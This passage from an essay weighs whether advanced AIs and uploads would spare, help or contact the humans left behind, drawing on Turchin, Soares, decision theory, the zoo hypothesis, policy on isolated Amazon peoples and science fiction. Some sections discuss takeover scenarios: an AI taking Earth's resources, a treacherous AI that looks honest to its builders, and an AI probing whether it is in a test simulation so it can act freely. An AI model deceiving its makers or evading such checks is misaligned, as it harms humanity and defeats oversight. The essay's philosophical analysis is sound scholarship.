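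This argument is persuasive to anyone willing to ignore their own position, but an indifferent mind has no reason to ignore its own. A mind willing to do that already has much of the concern for others that the rule was supposed to replace. Impartiality also does not always favour the people on Earth, since an impartial mind might prefer to use their sunlight to run a far larger number of happy uploads.

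### A mind that may have an audience

The argument from prudence assumes much less about the mind's character, because even a completely selfish mind has to consider how a superior would react if one might be watching.

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to suspect an audience in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He argued that at least one of three claims is very probably true. Almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of those that could run them bother to, or we are almost certainly living in one. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations run such simulations, and each of those runs N of them on average. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the share of all people who live in simulations is

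fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and the share is 99.9 per cent.

Bostrom also pointed out that simulators might reward or punish the people they simulate, perhaps on moral grounds, and might themselves live in somebody else's simulation. Even a civilisation that wasn't simulated couldn't be certain of that. He thought this could give everyone a selfish reason to behave well, and that knowing everyone else had the same reason would strengthen it.

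Turchin used the argument in his letter to future AIs. He argued that later minds would probably want to study the arrival of the first superintelligence and might simulate it many times, so a young AI should suspect it is in one of their simulations. He put the chance of that at 50 per cent, the chance that such a simulation tests the AI's behaviour at 10 per cent, and the chance that such a test is mainly about how the AI treats its creators at 10 per cent. Together these give a half per cent chance that the AI is in a test of that kind. He thought treating people well would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so the expected gain would be at least 5,000 times the resources used.

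This leaves out superiors who would punish a mind for sparing people. Let p be the chance that a superior rewards sparing and q the chance that one punishes it. Let B be the size of the reward or punishment as a share of the mind's resources, and c the cost of sparing. Sparing pays on average if

(p − q)B > c.

Turchin in effect sets q at zero and B at 1, because he expects simulators to switch off an AI that fails. A more cautious value for B would be 1 per cent. If c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, p must then exceed q by 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 22 million.

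So the mind needs very little belief in a watchful superior, but it does need to know whether such a superior is more likely to favour sparing people or destroying them. If p is 0.5 per cent and q is 0.4 per cent, the expected gain from sparing people is about 22,000 times what the mind gives up to do so. If q is 0.6 per cent, the mind loses just as much on average by sparing them, and would do better to destroy them even if it gave up nothing by sparing them.

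### What a superior might want

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares challenged this step of the argument. He asked why simulators would reward a mind for kindness to people rather than for achieving its own goals or filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. He thought that people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God in case he exists, has the same problem, because there could instead be a god who punishes belief.

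A mind with vast resources could try to satisfy many possible superiors at once. With 1 per cent of its resources, it could take 22 million precautions as small as sparing Earth. But there are more than 22 million possible demands, and some contradict each other, since one superior might want people spared and another might want them gone.

A better reply is that some tests are more likely than others. Anyone who builds a powerful mind has a good reason to check whether it would turn on its makers, and hardly anyone would want to reject minds that leave their makers alone. Turchin adds that an AI designing its own successor would run this test too, because the successor would soon be more powerful. A superior mind that feared a still more powerful one might also prefer to deal with minds that spare the weak.

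A superior might instead punish a mind for sparing people, if it expected them to build a dangerous rival or wanted the mind to use all available energy productively. These motives seem more specialised than a builder's ordinary wish to survive, so p probably exceeds q, though nobody can measure either. The reply also gives a mind more reason to spare humans who built an AI than to spare the neighbours of people who uploaded themselves, because a test of whether an AI harms its makers is less relevant to those neighbours.

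Turchin also answers an objection from Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft. Hobson argued that an AI that cares only about the real world may as well act as if it were there, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin replies that even in the real world, aliens or another AI on Earth might find out that the AI had betrayed its creators and refuse to deal with it. He adds that if its builders test AIs in simulations before releasing them, one that fails will never reach the real world it cares about.

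Soares doubts that the uncertainty would last. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation within it, and an advanced mind could test for this by, for example, factoring enormous numbers, whose factors are hard to find but easy to verify. It could also look for a convincing explanation of how it came to exist. Turchin answers that simulators could distort the mind's view of its own age and abilities, so that it believed it was as large as a galaxy. But if the mind starts with p at Turchin's half a per cent and takes q to be zero, contrary evidence as strong as about 17 coin tosses all landing heads would bring p below one in 22 million, and that does not seem much for a superintelligence to find.

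A young mind has more reason to fear a simulator than an old mind that has tested its surroundings for centuries. But an old mind still can't rule out other superiors. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after it first became visible, however carefully the mind had been looking. The mind's own successors are an even more likely source of trouble, because it may be planning to build them. The argument from prudence is more convincing if it rests on these possibilities than if it assumes the universe is a simulation.

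The prudential argument doesn't require the left behind to reciprocate, which some critics object they can't do, because any reward would come from superiors. Turchin compares this to judging a man by how he treats pets, children or employees. But an observer would learn little about a mind's character from seeing it leave Earth alone, since that means giving up almost nothing, and a ruthless mind that suspected it was being watched would do the same. The observer would learn a great deal from seeing it kill everyone to gain one part in 2.2 billion. Sparing people might therefore do more to avoid a bad reputation than to earn a reward.

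### Minds that choose alike

In 1983 the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality, a form of reasoning that links people's choices even when no one observes them. If several people face the same choice, reason equally well, and know these things about one another, they should expect to reach the same answer. Each should therefore choose whatever would be best if all of them chose it. In a prisoner's dilemma this means cooperating.

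In Good's rule, the others are more advanced minds. Suppose a superior uses the same reasoning to decide whether to spare an advanced mind as that mind uses for people. If the advanced mind concludes that it is sensible to take everything from the weak, it should expect its superior to conclude that it is sensible to take everything from it.

Hofstadter tried the idea out on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received $57. Instead, 14 defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Hofstadter's friends didn't all reason alike even with the same instructions, so minds separated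 by a million years of development might not either.

They may not need to reason very much alike, though. Let s be the chance that a mind has a superior able to destroy it, and r the amount by which its own decision to spare people raises the chance that the superior spares it. If being spared is worth everything the mind has, it should spare people when

s × r > c.

If s is one in a thousand, r only has to exceed about one in 2.2 million. Superiors with bizarre wishes weaken this argument less than they weaken the prudential one, because their choices would mostly be unrelated to the mind's own and so wouldn't count for or against sparing.

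Philosophers disagree about whether r should count at all, because the mind's decision doesn't cause its superior to do anything. The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it expected you to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. In one version you can see into both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends the standard view that you should take both, since you are then certain to get $1,000 more. Yet almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows that taking one box is rational. Under their functional decision theory, you should choose as if you were deciding what your method of reasoning produces wherever anyone uses or predicts it.

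In the version with visible boxes, the player is in a position like that of an advanced mind that a superior has already spared. The mind can see that it is alive, just as the player can see the million dollars. On the standard view, it can take people's sunlight without risking its life, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, it should ask what usually happens to minds that reason that way.

Even if these arguments are right about rationality, advanced minds might not reason as they recommend. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a theory can maximise expected utility by its own standard without helping the minds that follow it acquire more resources. If minds that ignored correlations between their own choices and those of other minds gained more resources, those left behind might have to deal with them.

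### Why Soares expects no help from decision theory

Soares accepts this kind of decision theory but thinks it gives people very little. He argues that minds that follow it cooperate to get what they want, not because they like cooperating. An AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only when this gets it more paperclips. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the AI decides, and powerless people are in much the same position as the rock.

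Turchin suggested that an AI might owe people something for creating it. He compared it to the passenger in the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and can pay his rescuer only after they reach town. A driver who can read the passenger's intentions will rescue him only if he would really pay, so the passenger benefits from being someone who would. Soares replies that people can't read an AI well enough. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI would later give them half the universe, and they release it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds good. They would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and it would keep the whole universe, so it gains nothing from being honest. People might do better with uploads, since a woman may have a fair idea of whether her brother keeps his promises, at least before he starts to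 rebuild himself.

The rock and hitchhiker examples don't settle whether Good's rule works, because in both the reward has to come from the weaker party. Soares does consider rewards from elsewhere, and accepts that an AI would cooperate with the rock if most of the agents it expected to deal with, weighted by their wealth, would judge it by how it treated rocks. This is very close to the Meta-Golden Rule. But he doesn't believe that the universe contains many such judges, and he doubts that together they would offer enough to make up for half the resources within the AI's reach.

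Half is a lot to give up. Leaving people their sunlight would take at most a billionth as much, so far fewer judges, or much less generous ones, would be enough. Soares concedes that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He still guesses that the AI would get more of what it wants by keeping even these, though he allows that his numbers and arguments might be wrong somewhere. He makes a strong case against large gifts, but his case against sparing people depends on a guess about how many judges there are, and the people who hope for such judges are also guessing.

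An advanced mind could also undermine its own hope of mercy by narrowing the rule to spare only minds nearly as able as itself, which would exclude people. If its superior reasons in the same way, the superior will draw the line just below its own level and leave this mind out. A mind that takes the correlation seriously should therefore spare those as far beneath it as it fears its superiors may be above it. This could become demanding, because people would have to consider what they owe to chickens and possibly to ants.

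People's record with animals is the only available evidence about how minds treat much weaker ones. Vinge wrote that if people managed to follow Good's rule, this might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. The record so far is mixed, since people protect whales and pay for rhino reserves but also kill tens of billions of chickens a year. However, people value eating chicken quite highly, so this doesn't show that they would refuse an animal something that cost them one part in 2.2 billion of their wealth.

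Of the three connections, prudence gives the strongest reason to minds that don't already care about people. Impartiality is a sound reason only for minds that accept it, and those minds would probably spare people anyway. Correlated choice depends on a disputed theory of rationality and on superiors who reason in a similar way. Prudence requires only a slight chance of meeting someone stronger who is slightly more likely to object to killing people than to approve of it. But a mind could easily be wrong about which reaction is more likely, and if approval were more likely, the same calculation would favor destroying people.

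### Whether the rule asks for more than sparing

Help could take even less energy than sparing, so energy would matter less than what an advanced mind would want from its own superiors. Almost any mind would want them to spare it, because it could achieve few of its goals if they killed it or took everything it had. But many minds wouldn't want a superior to educate them, manage their affairs or redesign them. The rule therefore supports sparing much more broadly than it supports most kinds of help.

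Rescue is an exception. Nearly any mind would want its superiors to warn it, and preferably protect it, if a danger that only they could see were about to destroy it. By the same rule, an advanced mind should warn people about an approaching asteroid or deflect it.

For other kinds of help, the rule can go wrong because the mind consults its own wishes. A mind that longed to be absorbed by something greater might absorb people, believing it was treating them as it would want to be treated. Writers on relations with aliens have met the same difficulty. *Xenology*, a study of extraterrestrial life, includes the suggestion that alien civilisations should apply the Golden Rule to one another. The American lawyer Andrew Haley, whose work on "metalaw" Vinge came across while looking for Good's rule, preferred the rule that we should do to others as they would have us do to them. Haley's rule protects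 people from a mind with strange tastes, but it requires the mind to find out what people want.

A mind that acts only from prudence would also do no more than it thought a superior would require. Soares suggests that an AI might kill everyone but keep scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens willing to buy them. In 2023, Miller and his co-authors published an open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. One reader worried that such arguments might persuade an AI to keep people alive without making their lives worth living. A reply with the same main title accepted some of the letter's arguments as reasons to keep a few humans, but nowhere near the present number. Clarke had already guessed that a world run by machines would need no more than a million people.

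Seneca wanted more than this for slaves. He praised Lucilius for living on friendly terms with his slaves, and argued that masters should talk and eat with them, but he did not ask masters to free them. An advanced mind could follow his advice faithfully, treating people as friends and talking with them regularly, and still decide everything important about their lives.

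## Why minds that care might still stay silent

An advanced mind might want to help the people it left behind but decide that contact would harm them. A parent may keep quiet while a child struggles with a puzzle, and a doctor with a cold stays out of a ward full of newborns. Non-interference is a policy of withholding contact from a less advanced society for that society's sake. Most arguments for it come from attempts to explain why humans have never heard from aliens, so they need some adjusting before they apply to minds from the same planet as the people they left.

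### Letting others develop in their own way

The futurist John Smart gave one such argument in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He thinks advanced civilisations turn to "inner space" instead of spreading across the galaxy. They build ever smaller, denser and faster computers until they live in something like a black hole and have in effect left the visible universe. He takes the idea from biology, where some processes are predictable and others are not. Identical twins grow the same organs in the same order, but their fingerprints differ. For Smart, the turn inward is predictable, like the growth of organs, while what each civilisation learns along the way varies, like fingerprints.

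Civilisations on this path would have little time to talk to one another. A radio signal takes more than eight years to reach the nearest star and come back, which would feel like more than eight million years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. In a passage in 33rd Square's *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), Smart suggests that two-way exchanges may happen only between neighbouring stars, and only very briefly before the civilisations turn inward. He thinks advanced civilisations would also avoid sending one-way messages and probes, because these would make the younger civilisations that received them more alike. He expects civilisations to merge in some form eventually, and two that had learned everything from the same source would have little to teach each other.

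This is a good reason to withhold an encyclopaedia, but it hardly applies to a warning. A note giving the date of an asteroid impact would leave people's art, science and politics much as they were, while a civilisation destroyed by the asteroid could no longer contribute any variety. The argument also matters less for people left behind on Earth than for aliens, because those people already share the departed minds' history and science until the departure. A letter would make them only a little more similar to the departed minds. And if they have refused enhancement for generations, they may never join the merger that Smart has in mind.

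If Smart is right that advanced minds end up inside black holes, their silence might not be a choice. Nothing inside a black hole can send a signal out, so a mind would have to leave any message before it entered and couldn't send or correct one afterwards.

*The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) presents the idea that ethics and empathy may develop naturally as intelligences form networks. If so, restraint would explain advanced minds' silence better than indifference would. But it would also be much harder to explain why such minds stayed silent during a plague.

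### Knowledge that enables harm

A message could also be dangerous because of what its readers did with it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term for risks that arise when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* sets out his definitions. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but sometimes a general idea is enough to create the risk. Drawing attention to something people already know can also be dangerous.

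The obvious precaution, which Christiano has also discussed, is to leave out information about weapons. But useful knowledge is often hard to separate from dangerous knowledge, since a cheap way to power a city may also make it cheap to destroy one. Advanced minds might mention in passing, in a friendly letter, that they get their energy from a device the size of a suitcase. Readers would then know that such a device is possible, and somebody would start trying to build one.

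The senders also cannot choose who reads what they leave. Anything left for the survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* would also be available to the murderer among them and to the Peace Authority.

These reasons justify editing a message rather than sending nothing. A message such as "We left by choice, and we wish you well" contains no blueprint, and it would settle the question that divides Vinge's survivors. Advanced minds could also leave medicine without the recipe, although the medicine would run out. And withholding dangerous knowledge achieves less the closer people are to discovering it themselves. If they are ten years away from building a terrible weapon, advice on how to live with it may help them more than keeping them ignorant until then.

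### A wilderness area or zoo

The American astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it has set Earth aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". In a later paper, *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he supported this with a claim by Kuiper and Morris (1977) that full access to a superior civilisation's knowledge would cut short humanity's own development. This could happen if people stopped investigating questions because they could look up the answers.

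Ball acknowledged a rival explanation, that aliens might know about humans and ignore them because humans neither threaten them nor have anything they want. He called this likely but very unpopular, since people like to feel important. He also suspected that an Earthlike planet is to such minds what an empty eggshell is to a bird.

The main objection to the zoo hypothesis is that it requires everyone to keep the secret. One dissenter with a transmitter could end the silence, just as one careless mind could ruin a planet the others had spared. Thousands of alien species with separate histories would have to adopt the same rule, or some power would have to impose it on them all. If life is common, there are more potential dissenters. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) notes that finding life of independent origin elsewhere in the solar system, such as on Titan, would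 imply that the galaxy contains billions of living worlds.

Whether the objection applies to minds that left Earth depends on how many there are. If there is only one machine, nobody can overrule its decision to stay silent. But if a million people became uploads and agreed never to write home, and one in a hundred thousand broke the rule each year to contact a sister or an old friend, about ten letters would arrive annually. Complete silence from a large group of former humans would therefore suggest that somebody was strictly enforcing the rule, that the uploads were unable to write, or that almost none of them wanted to.

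Enforcing non-interference also raises a moral problem. In *A Darkling Sea* (2014), a novel by the American writer James Cambias, a star-faring species called the Sholen refuse to interfere with the intelligent natives of an icy moon-like world, and they demand that human scientists working on its sea floor do the same. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes Cambias calling such policies "a mix of outrageous arrogance and equally overblown self-loathing". The charge of arrogance is fair if the people being kept from contact would want it and nobody has asked them, but much less fair if they have already said no.

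### The no-contact rule for isolated peoples

The astronomer Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien signals, did not expect anyone to practise such restraint. He wrote that human history does not support an ethic of non-intervention, and that there was no evidence humans would adopt one if they colonised other stars. He was right about most of human history, but Brazil's treatment of isolated peoples in the Amazon is a partial exception.

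For decades Brazil sent missions to force contact on isolated Indigenous peoples. According to Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy*, disease and violence wiped out whole tribes soon after first contact and reduced others to a few survivors. In the late 1980s FUNAI, the government's Indigenous affairs department, gave up forced contact and began protecting the land of peoples who remained isolated.

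Survival International, a London organisation, campaigns for uncontacted peoples' right to remain isolated. Its *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Its first argument against contact is that these peoples have no immunity to many common infections. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people.

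Survival's other main argument is about consent. Isolated peoples know that outsiders exist and choose to avoid them, often marking their hunting paths with crossed spears or setting snares. International law requires outsiders to get consent before they do anything on Indigenous land, and nobody can get it from people who refuse to meet them. Wamaxuá, an Awá man who used to live in the forest, says that if he met uncontacted Awá he would tell them, "There's nothing in the outside for you!" Campaigners selected his testimony, but he has experienced both ways of life, unlike most people who argue about the policy.

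Two American anthropologists, Walker and Hill (2015), challenged the policy in *Protecting isolated tribes*, published in the journal *Science*. They argued that isolated peoples are not really isolated, because they have occasional encounters with outsiders who bring in disease. They recommended controlled contact, with food and round-the-clock medical care for as long as people need it. "People are going extinct while the world watches," Walker told VICE News. Hill had worked with isolated tribes for nearly thirty years, according to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, Walker and Hill believe isolated people would leap at the chance of contact once they realised that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them.

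Survival International (2015) replied that the contacts the two anthropologists cited as fairly safe had in fact been catastrophic and left many people dead. Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that FUNAI had published an open letter from eighteen experts rejecting the claim that isolation was "not viable in the long term". The journalist David Hill argued in *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* (2015) that controlled contact would violate people's rights as well as threaten their lives.

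Part of this dispute is about two quantities. Let h be the chance that loggers, miners or missionaries reach a group that the government leaves alone, and let m be the share of the group that would die after controlled contact. If uncontrolled contact kills 80 per cent, leaving the group alone saves more lives on average when

0.8h < m.

If good doctors could keep m down to 20 per cent, isolation would be safer only while h stayed below 25 per cent. Walker and Hill think that h is high and that m could be low. Their critics think that guards can lower h, and that past contacts show that m is high.

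Survival's recent figures partly support both sides. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups and mining more than 40 per cent, and Survival warns that almost half of them could be wiped out within ten years. These figures are a strong argument for protecting the groups' land, but they also suggest that h is high where nobody protects it. The ten-year figure is uncertain. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he lacked the information to endorse it, although he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point.

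The formula counts only deaths. Contacted peoples nearly always lose land too, and those who have refused contact have a claim to be left alone even if they would live longer with doctors nearby. The critics have the better case where a government can guard the land.

### What advanced minds could do that a ministry can't

Advanced minds could make contact much more safely than FUNAI can. They could presumably cure any infection they brought, or talk to people by radio and bring none. That would put m close to zero, and isolation would then save lives only if h were close to zero as well. They could also learn the language before saying anything, and they would not have to rely on a few guards to keep armed gangs out of a forest. The best argument for leaving isolated peoples alone therefore gives advanced minds little reason to leave the rest of humanity alone.

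Better foresight would also weaken the argument from information hazards, because a mind that could predict what people would do with each paragraph of a message could leave out the dangerous ones. But if Roden is right that some outcomes can't be inferred without letting events run, even a very able mind might not know what its message would lead to two centuries later.

The argument from consent applies only to some of those left behind. People who turned down enhancement and asked the departing minds to leave them alone would be in much the same position as the Awá who stay in the forest, but somebody who wakes up in an empty city hasn't refused anything. Survival's principle that "no contact means no consent, and no consent means no contact" protects people who are hiding, but it would also mean that people looking for someone to talk to never get the chance to agree.

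Advanced minds could leave people a way to call them, which would reveal that somebody was there and perhaps little else. Anyone who wanted silence could ignore it, so the people affected would decide whether to make contact.

Kuiper and Morris's worry that people would lose interest in their own discoveries holds up better than the others, because no medicine would prevent it. The problem would probably get worse as the gap between people and advanced minds widened. A mind that understood people well and still kept quiet would more likely be trying to protect their independence than their health.

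### A war that began with good intentions

In his novel *Look to Windward* (2000), Iain M. Banks imagined what could happen if advanced minds did interfere. The Culture, a rich and easygoing civilisation in which people live alongside enormously intelligent AIs called Minds, likes to improve other societies, sometimes secretly. The Chelgrians have a caste system whose lowest members count as barely human, so the Culture manipulates their politics until a low-caste candidate wins high office and begins reforms. The lower castes then gain control of the military and take revenge on the higher ones. According to Wrong Questions' review, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), the war kills five billion people and stops only when the Culture admits what it did.

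Banks explained the mistake and spoke of millions of dead in an interview quoted in *LOOK TO WINDWARD was published in 2000*. The Culture's agents were so sure of success that they had made an art of using as few resources as possible, and this time they used too few. This should worry anyone who hopes that advanced minds would help because it would take them almost no effort. A mind that cared only slightly about people might put little effort into helping them, and the help could be worse than none.

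The novel is a less convincing argument for leaving people alone. Wrong Questions points out that it is easy to condemn an intervention that kills billions, and that the harder question is whether the Culture should interfere when its plans work, as they nearly always do. The reviewer also thinks the Chelgrians would never have abolished their castes by themselves. If the Culture had stayed away, there would have been no war, but high-caste Chelgrians would have kept abusing their servants, as one officer in the novel still does when he bullies and murders a servant. Non-interference also has victims, but they are easier to overlook because the minds that stayed away did not harm them directly.

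Some Chelgrians have Sublimed, which in Banks's novels means leaving the physical world for a higher form of existence. These Chelgrians, called the Chelgrian-Puen, have kept in touch with the rest and run a heaven for the recorded personalities of the dead. This is a generous gift to those left behind, but the Chelgrian-Puen refuse to admit the war dead until an equal number of the Culture's people have died. A grieving soldier named Quilan therefore travels to a Culture world to destroy the Mind that runs it, which would kill about a tenth of the inhabitants. The Mind finds out and stops him.

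The values of the Chelgrian-Puen seem to have drifted very little. The Culture Wiki's *Caste War* traces their demand to an ancient custom about how the war dead earn their place in heaven, and they also enforce the caste system. They still remember their people, but they have kept all their people's cruelties too. Lasting concern looked like the best hope for those left behind. Here it is dangerous because it comes with everything else the departed used to believe, and because they control entry to a heaven that everyone below them badly wants to reach.

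The alternative looks no better for the left behind in Banks's novel, where a Mind built without any cultural baggage always Sublimes immediately. On that view, advanced minds would either leave at once or stay in touch and bring their old prejudices with them. But this is Banks's assumption, and not all his characters fit it. The Mind that Quilan comes to kill has plenty of baggage, including terrible memories of an earlier war, and still works hard to make his visit pleasant. The story doesn't explain why the Chelgrian-Puen could not have kept their affection and dropped the vendetta.

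### What silent minds would still do

Protecting people without contacting them is possible, but it takes continuing work. Brazilian officials fly over the forest to monitor isolated groups, and in Peru Indigenous guards staff a control post to protect a reserve. Advanced minds that avoided contact would probably do similar work, such as deflecting asteroids, keeping dangerous visitors away and dismantling their own weapons before they left. None of the arguments for silence justifies letting everyone die, because people can't develop in their own way or discover anything for themselves if they are extinct.

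Silence alone would not help those left behind choose between extinction, indifference and restraint, because all three would produce it. A catastrophe that advanced minds could easily have prevented without being noticed would give them more evidence. Suppose they initially think the three explanations are equally likely. Extinct minds could not have stopped the catastrophe, and indifferent ones would not have tried. If restrained minds would have let it happen only one time in ten, the chance that such minds are quietly protecting people falls from one in three to one in 21.

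Evidence of protection would be harder to find, because a deflected asteroid looks the same as no asteroid. But over a very long time, a lack of disasters could become suspicious. A common estimate is that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every half a million years. That makes about a hundred impacts in the fifty million years that Vinge's survivors skipped, with about thirty on land. If the survivors searched the continents and found no large crater from that period, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The test would fail if the guardians stopped only asteroids big enough to wipe out humanity. Asteroids ten kilometres wide hit roughly once every hundred million years, so there would be about a 61 per cent chance of none in fifty million years even without guardians.

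Two events in Vinge's novel count against a hidden protector. The Korolevs had to rescue the Peace Authority themselves, and nobody answered Marta's signals in her forty years alone. Minds with a strict enough rule against intervening might have seen both emergencies and done nothing, perhaps because they expected the Korolevs to manage the rescue. But Marta was asking for help, and concerns about consent, disease or spreading dangerous knowledge would not have justified refusing her.

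## Whether the left behind could understand a message

Even if advanced minds wrote to the people they left behind, those people might not understand the message. The writer Ted Chiang imagined a mild version of this problem in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story that *Nature* published in 2000.

The story is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. A gene therapy for embryos has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than everyone else. They publish by digital neural transfer, which ordinary human brains cannot use. Human journals print second-hand accounts in human language, and even the most brilliant human readers find these puzzling. Nobody has sent the journal any original research for twenty-five years.

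Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest try to interpret what metahumans have already done. Some study the translated papers, which run to terabytes, and others take metahuman appliances apart to work out the physics behind them. Still others observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a giant collider under the Gobi Desert. Critics compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel tools. The editor replies that the comparison would be fairer if humans and metahumans were competing. But both live in an economy of abundance, the editor says, and humans enjoy many benefits of metahuman science and face no threat of extinction.

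Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, are less cheerful than the editor and read the story as being about "a constant state of being overpowered". Both views fit the text, because metahumans take nothing from human scientists but decide which questions get serious attention.

### A need that nobody noticed

The editor's best argument for continuing human research is that it might find a therapy that gradually raises adults to the metahuman level. The existing gene therapy works only before an embryo's brain begins to form, so no adult can become a metahuman. The editor thinks it "might not even occur to metahumans" to look for another therapy, because their advantages tend to make them unaware of human concerns.

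So the left behind could go without what they most want even if the advanced minds wish them well, could easily provide it, and have no policy of silence. People with good eyesight print medicine labels in tiny type without meaning any harm. A mind that could design the therapy could presumably also work out that people wanted it, but only if it thought to ask.

The obvious remedy is to tell the metahumans, but the editor never mentions anyone trying. This kind of neglect is more likely when messages travel only one way, because readers can't point out what the sender missed. People who ask departing minds for help should therefore list even the needs that seem obvious.

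In Chiang's story, metahumans write their papers for one another, and humans, as the title suggests, pick up what falls from the table. A mind writing a letter to people could instead choose its words and topics to suit them. That would make the message easier to understand, but people might still have too much to read, have no way to ask questions, or be unable to grasp some of the ideas.

### Too much to read

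Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Coupé and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, then multiplied each reader's speed, in syllables per second, by the average information in a syllable of that language. A syllable carries more information when it is harder to predict from the one before. A Vietnamese syllable carries about 8 bits and a Basque one 4.8, but people tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less.

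A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so hearing one read aloud would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 39 ≈ 2.05 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 6,500 years without a break.

Conversation is slower still. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) estimates that it conveys about 13 bits of information a second. The paper used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given roughly the previous half-minute of talk. The rate is low because much of what people say is easy to guess. At that rate, the terabyte would take about 19,000 years.

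Pictures would not remove the limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimates that information flows from the eye to the brain at roughly ten million bits a second, but that the serial stage of human thought, which handles one thing after another, runs at only tens of bits a second. A person could therefore look at a terabyte of pictures in about nine days and take in almost none of it.

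A society can read much more than one person can. Someone who listened for eight hours a day for sixty years would hear about three gigabytes, so 325 people could cover a terabyte in their lifetimes. A civilisation of billions could easily spare that many, but Vinge's survivors number fewer than two hundred and have a colony to build. No single reader would know everything in the terabyte, but people already divide knowledge among themselves in this way. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), a record of an email debate about Vinge's ideas, Damien Sullivan says he has heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747.

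A considerate writer could also keep the message short. Ten minutes of speech carries about three kilobytes of information, which is enough for a warning, a farewell and directions to a library. The library would need a good index, and whoever wrote it would greatly influence what people learned.

### Minds that have to wait

Minds that run at different speeds can still read each other's letters, but they would find it hard to ask each other questions about them. If a mind runs a million times faster than a human one and a person takes an hour to reply, the mind waits 114 years of its own time. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a milder case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so just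 over an hour would be more accurate.) That mind would have a tedious but bearable wait of about fourteen months for the hour-long reply.

Ordinary conversation depends on much quicker feedback. Bergey and DeDeo found that listeners say something like "yeah" or "mhm" about every 23 seconds. On average, the speaker's words become more predictable just before these responses and less predictable just after, so listeners seem to be signaling that they're ready for something new. To a mind running a million times faster, 23 seconds would feel like nearly nine months, and if it won't wait that long, it has to guess where its readers will get lost.

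The advanced mind may also change while it waits. Suppose it revises itself once in each of its own days, and its concern for people fades by 1 per cent each time, as in the earlier example about sunlight. After about three minutes of human time, it would care too little about people to spare Earth. Anyone who then sent a follow-up question would be writing to a very different mind from the one that left the message.

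A fast mind could avoid the wait by leaving a copy of itself running at human speed. The copy would need only about a millionth as much computing power and would change a million times more slowly, measured in human time.

The original would probably become more than a fast mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on kinds of superintelligence, includes his claim that each kind could eventually produce the others. A fast mind might therefore build a better one, or become one. If it wanted to write to people in terms they could follow, it would be better to write before that happened.

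### Ideas that might not fit

In the 1998 debate, Vinge said the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human or, he joked, between a goldfish and a human. Others compared people to insects and concluded that people could understand nothing about more advanced minds.

The American programmer Hal Finney thought this was hasty. Finney (1998), in *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, pointed out that insects may not understand anything in the human sense, so their failure to understand humans is unsurprising. But an insect has a working model of its surroundings, even if it is pure instinct. Finney asked whether that model predicts humans about as well as it predicts everything else. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and some humans do try to catch butterflies, so its model works. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off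 humans successfully. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about advanced minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

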